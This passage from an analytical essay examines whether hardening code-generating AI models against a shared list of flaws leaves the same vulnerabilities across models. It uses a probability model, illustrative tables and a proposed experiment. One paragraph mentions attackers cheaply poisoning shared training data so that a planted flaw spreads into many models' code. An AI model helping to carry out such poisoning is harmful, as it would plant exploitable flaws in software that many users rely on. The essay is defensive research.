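However, ProSec starts from a list of flaw types, and two developers who start from the same public list may both neglect flaws missing from it. This could explain the uneven gains in Veracode's tests, where models from many companies do well on SQL injection and badly on log injection. A simpler possible explanation is that log injection is hard for any model to avoid.

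Shared data also creates a risk that the four premises leave out. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research finding that attackers could tamper with web-scale training data at modest cost. A flaw planted in a dataset that several developers use could end up in the code that all their models generate.

### Whether the same flaws remain

Even if two developers harden their models against the same list, the programs may not keep the same flaws. That depends on how often each model writes the flaws that the list leaves out. Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, worked out the mathematics for software written by separate teams. He assumes a fixed pool of possible flaws, where flaw i appears in each program with probability s(i), independently of everything else. Two programs then both contain flaw i with probability s(i)², and the expected proportion of one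 program's flaws that the other also has is

```
β  =  Σ s(i)²  /  Σ s(i)
```

Bishop calculates how β changes when testing removes some of the flaws. The same calculation works for hardening. Take an invented pool of two frequent flaws, each in half of all programs, and ten rare ones, each in a tenth. Two companies then harden their models in one of four ways:

| What hardening removes | Flaws per program | Flaws that two programs share | β |
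|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 0.60 | 30% |
| One frequent and five rare flaws, the same for both models | 1.0 | 0.30 | 30% |
| Half of all occurrences, at random and separately for each model | 1.0 | 0.15 | 15% |
| The ten rare flaws | 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| The two frequent flaws | 1.0 | 0.10 | 10% |

All four ways halve the average number of flaws, so they would look the same on a benchmark that reports only averages. When both companies remove the same flaws without regard to frequency, the remaining flaws are shared to the same degree as before, and the number of shared flaws falls by half. This supports only a modest form of the third premise. When hardening removes only rare flaws, shared flaws make up a larger part of what is left, but their number still falls slightly.

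Some hardening methods probably fail to remove frequent flaws. Reinforcement learning gets no signal from a flaw that appears in every attempt at a prompt, and co-decoding does little when the main model gives the unsafe token a much higher probability than the safe one. Other methods concentrate on common flaws. For example, a quarter of He and Vechev's training pairs concern SQL injection, so training on them should make that flaw less frequent.

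Bishop's assumptions have some support from human-written software. If faults had occurred independently in the Knight and Leveson experiment, about five of the 27 programs would have been fault-free, and six were. But those were functional faults, and nobody has checked the assumptions for security flaws in generated code. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) uses a more general model in which tasks differ in difficulty. Testing never makes a task harder in this model, but it can increase or decrease the differences between tasks, and the correlation rises or falls with them. Popov and Littlewood left open what kind of testing would decrease the differences.

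The main empirical objection to the third premise is that models keep distinct profiles of flaws. When Kordonsky and colleagues used another model's profile to predict an application's flaws, the share of applications with at least one correct prediction fell by 14 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26 for Grok. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), an analysis of public GitHub repositories, found that ChatGPT's Python code often failed to release resources such as open files (CWE-772), while Copilot's did not.

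The same analysis found that flaw rates depended more on the programming language than on the AI tool. Between 16% and 19% of the Python code had a flaw, whichever tool wrote it, compared with about 9% of the JavaScript and 3% to 7% of the TypeScript. Similar rates do not prove that the flaws are the same, and developers may use each language for different work. But the results give little reason to expect switching tools to remove most of the flaws. Kordonsky and colleagues' wrong profiles also kept roughly three-quarters of their coverage, so the models' flaws were only partly distinct.

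### Whether one discovery reaches many systems

A recurring flaw is easier to defend against than one that differs each time. Kordonsky and colleagues narrowed an application's likely flaws to those covered by about five CodeQL rules or eight Semgrep rules, out of the hundreds or thousands the tools offer. A security team that knows which model wrote an application could check for those flaws first.

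This advantage is smaller for residual flaws. The profiles list only flaws that an analyser already reports, while a model hardened against that analyser is left mainly with flaws the analyser misses, as in the earlier example of layered defences. An attacker who finds such a flaw before defenders write a rule for it benefits from its recurrence.

The developer of a widely used model can also correct a flaw once and improve all the code the model writes from then on, whereas human programmers each have to learn about the mistake. But the correction does not reach code that has already shipped or copies of an open model that people have downloaded. A corrected model working in an old repository may also copy the flaw from the surrounding file, as Copilot did in 2021.

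The most important objection is that developers can choose to harden against a recurring flaw, which lowers both the flaw rate and the shared risk, as in the last row of the table. The placeholder secret that recurred in Invicti's generated applications is a good candidate. Training a model to write applications that won't start without a freshly generated key would barely change most benchmark scores, but it could stop one known key from opening many systems. The four premises are therefore an argument against choosing targets by their effect on the average, not against hardening itself.

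### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could test the argument with open models, which they can harden themselves. They would need three versions of each model: the original, one hardened with the usual public pairs and CodeQL, and one hardened with different data and exploit tests. Every version would write the same applications many times, and researchers would run the same attacks against every program. BaxBench already has suitable tasks and attacks. If each version of four models wrote 20 programs for each of BaxBench's 392 tasks, the study would produce 94,080 programs. Almeida and colleagues requested 74,400 programs for their study of functional failures, though theirs were much shorter.

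Suppose an attack succeeds against b of the n programs that one version of a model wrote for a task. The researchers would calculate

```
p  =  average of  b / n
J  =  average of  b(b − 1) / [ n(n − 1) ]
```

over all combinations of task and attack. The flaw rate p is the chance that an attack succeeds against one program, and J is the chance that it succeeds against two different programs for the same task. If flaws were independent, J would equal p². For programs from two models, the researchers would multiply the two success rates for each attack before averaging, and compare the result with the product of the models' flaw rates.

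J/p is the chance that an attack which works on one program also works on another. Here are three invented outcomes for a method that halves the flaw rate:

| | p | J | J if independent | J/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 40% | 25% | 16% | 63% |
| After, if every task's flaw rate halves | 20% | 6% | 4% | 31% |
| After, if half of the flawed tasks become safe and the rest stay the same | 20% | 12.5% | 4% | 63% |
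| After, if mostly scattered flaws disappear | 20% | 16% | 4% | 80% |

If the argument is right, J/p should stay about the same or rise. A clear fall would count against it. The version hardened with different data would test the second premise. If two models share fewer flaws when hardened with different data and checkers than with the same ones, similar hardening is part of the cause.

Comparing the same tasks before and after hardening would also largely avoid the problem of uneven task difficulty in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, because both measurements would include the hard tasks.

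The main results of the experiment should cover only programs that work, because an attack cannot succeed against an empty function. A separate count should cover the programs that hardening broke. The people who train the models should not see the attacks. Testing the original models twice would show how much J/p varies by chance. Even a careful experiment would miss flaws for which nobody had written an attack, and these may matter most to an attacker.

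### Testing for recurrence

Developers could check a model for recurring flaws before releasing it. They would have it build features such as logins, file uploads and payments many times, in different applications and from reworded prompts, and record which flaws return in the same place. Kordonsky and colleagues propose a set of such tests for each sensitive feature, which developers could repeat whenever they change the model.

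Recurrence tests need not cost much. Kordonsky and colleagues spent about $420 on generating and analysing 900 applications, and their predictions stopped improving after about 20 applications per model. But their method relies on analysers, so it would miss the residual flaws that analysers cannot detect. Exploit tests would find some of these flaws, but someone has to write the tests. Recurrence tests also only reveal a problem. Developers would still have to correct the model, and until they did, a published list of its recurring flaws would help attackers.

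### A different model as reviewer

A second model can catch flaws the first one missed only if it doesn't miss the same ones. In *QuiLL*, models tended to recognise the same flaws. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for three models that answered programming questions containing vulnerable code. On average, they warned about 30% of the vulnerabilities in one set of questions and 14% in another, and they were consistently better at noticing certain types. Nobody had asked them to look for flaws, so a proper review would find more, but perhaps not different types.

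The benefit of voting depends on which models are combined. In the voting experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, groups of three programs from the least correlated pair of models achieved 59% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 27% for groups from a single model. With one pair of weak models, groups of five were less reliable than their average member. A company should therefore measure which flaws a reviewer catches that the first model misses, rather than assume that using a different supplier is enough.

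Having two models write the same program and comparing the results is a poor substitute for a review. Popov and Littlewood warn that this kind of testing makes each version more reliable but makes the versions less diverse. The comparison reveals a mistake only if the versions behave differently, so it misses flaws they share.

A review adds at least one model call per change, and a fuller procedure like Kabanov's costs several times as much as writing the code alone. A weak reviewer can also do harm by requiring changes to code that was already secure.

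### Diversity in training and generation

If developers trained their models on different security data, the models might keep different flaws, as in the third row of Bishop's example. No experiment has tested this for security flaws. Good data is also scarce, and lower-quality data could make the models more varied but less secure, as SVEN's results with unchecked pairs suggest.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more random, requires far fewer resources. Almeida and colleagues found that programs generated at higher temperatures failed together less often on two of three tasks, with almost no difference on the third. On one of the two tasks where joint failures fell, however, the number of programs that passed at least one test also fell, from 3,723 to 1,964, as the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.5.

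Randomness may also affect some flaws more than others. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that use a model's activations, before it writes any code, to predict whether the code will be vulnerable. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.75 for flaws in how a program handles input and 0.67 for flaws that depend on a single word or value, such as a file permission. The paper concludes that the code's structure is set early, while single choices depend on token sampling. If so, a higher temperature would vary the single choices but leave structural flaws more alike. The difference is modest, though, and one single-choice flaw, weak use of the AES cipher, was easier to predict than the average input flaw.

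Random choices can raise the flaw rate when the model is more likely to write the safe version, as in the SQL example from the first section. When the unsafe version is more likely, they make some programs safe when all would otherwise have the same flaw.

Asking a model for an unusual solution seems to bring little benefit. Nogueira and colleagues found that such a prompt hardly changed how often programs failed together, and 38% of the programs were fully correct, compared with 40% for an ordinary prompt. Weak models can also make diversity look more valuable than it is. Almeida and colleagues paired human programs with programs from open models and calculated that, in one case, the pairs were over 2.9 million times as reliable as single programs, but they attribute the pairs' reliability almost entirely to the human programs.

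### Safe defaults and memory-safe languages

Some tools make certain flaws impossible or hard to write. A memory-safe language such as Rust normally prevents a program from reading or writing outside the memory it has reserved. Bishop notes that some technologies rule out such errors entirely, which makes s(i) zero in his formula. A web framework can do something similar for other flaws, for instance by neutralising users' text before it reaches a page or by generating a random signing key for each installation. These measures lower both the flaw rate and the shared risk, whichever model writes the code.

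There is little direct evidence on how much memory-safe languages improve generated code. Memory safety does not prevent most web flaws. Python is memory-safe, yet it had the highest flaw rate in the GitHub analysis. A model may also be less capable in the safer language. In the tests by Nogueira and colleagues, 36% of Rust programs were fully correct, compared with 35% for C and 42% for C++.

Choosing rare tools for the sake of diversity is riskier. On one of the tasks set by Almeida and colleagues, 66% of the Pascal programs failed to compile or failed every test, probably because the models had seen little Pascal in training. BaxBench found that models also wrote less secure back ends in less popular frameworks. Popular frameworks carry a different risk, since a flaw in a default setting can affect every application that relies on it, but their maintainers can fix that setting in one release.
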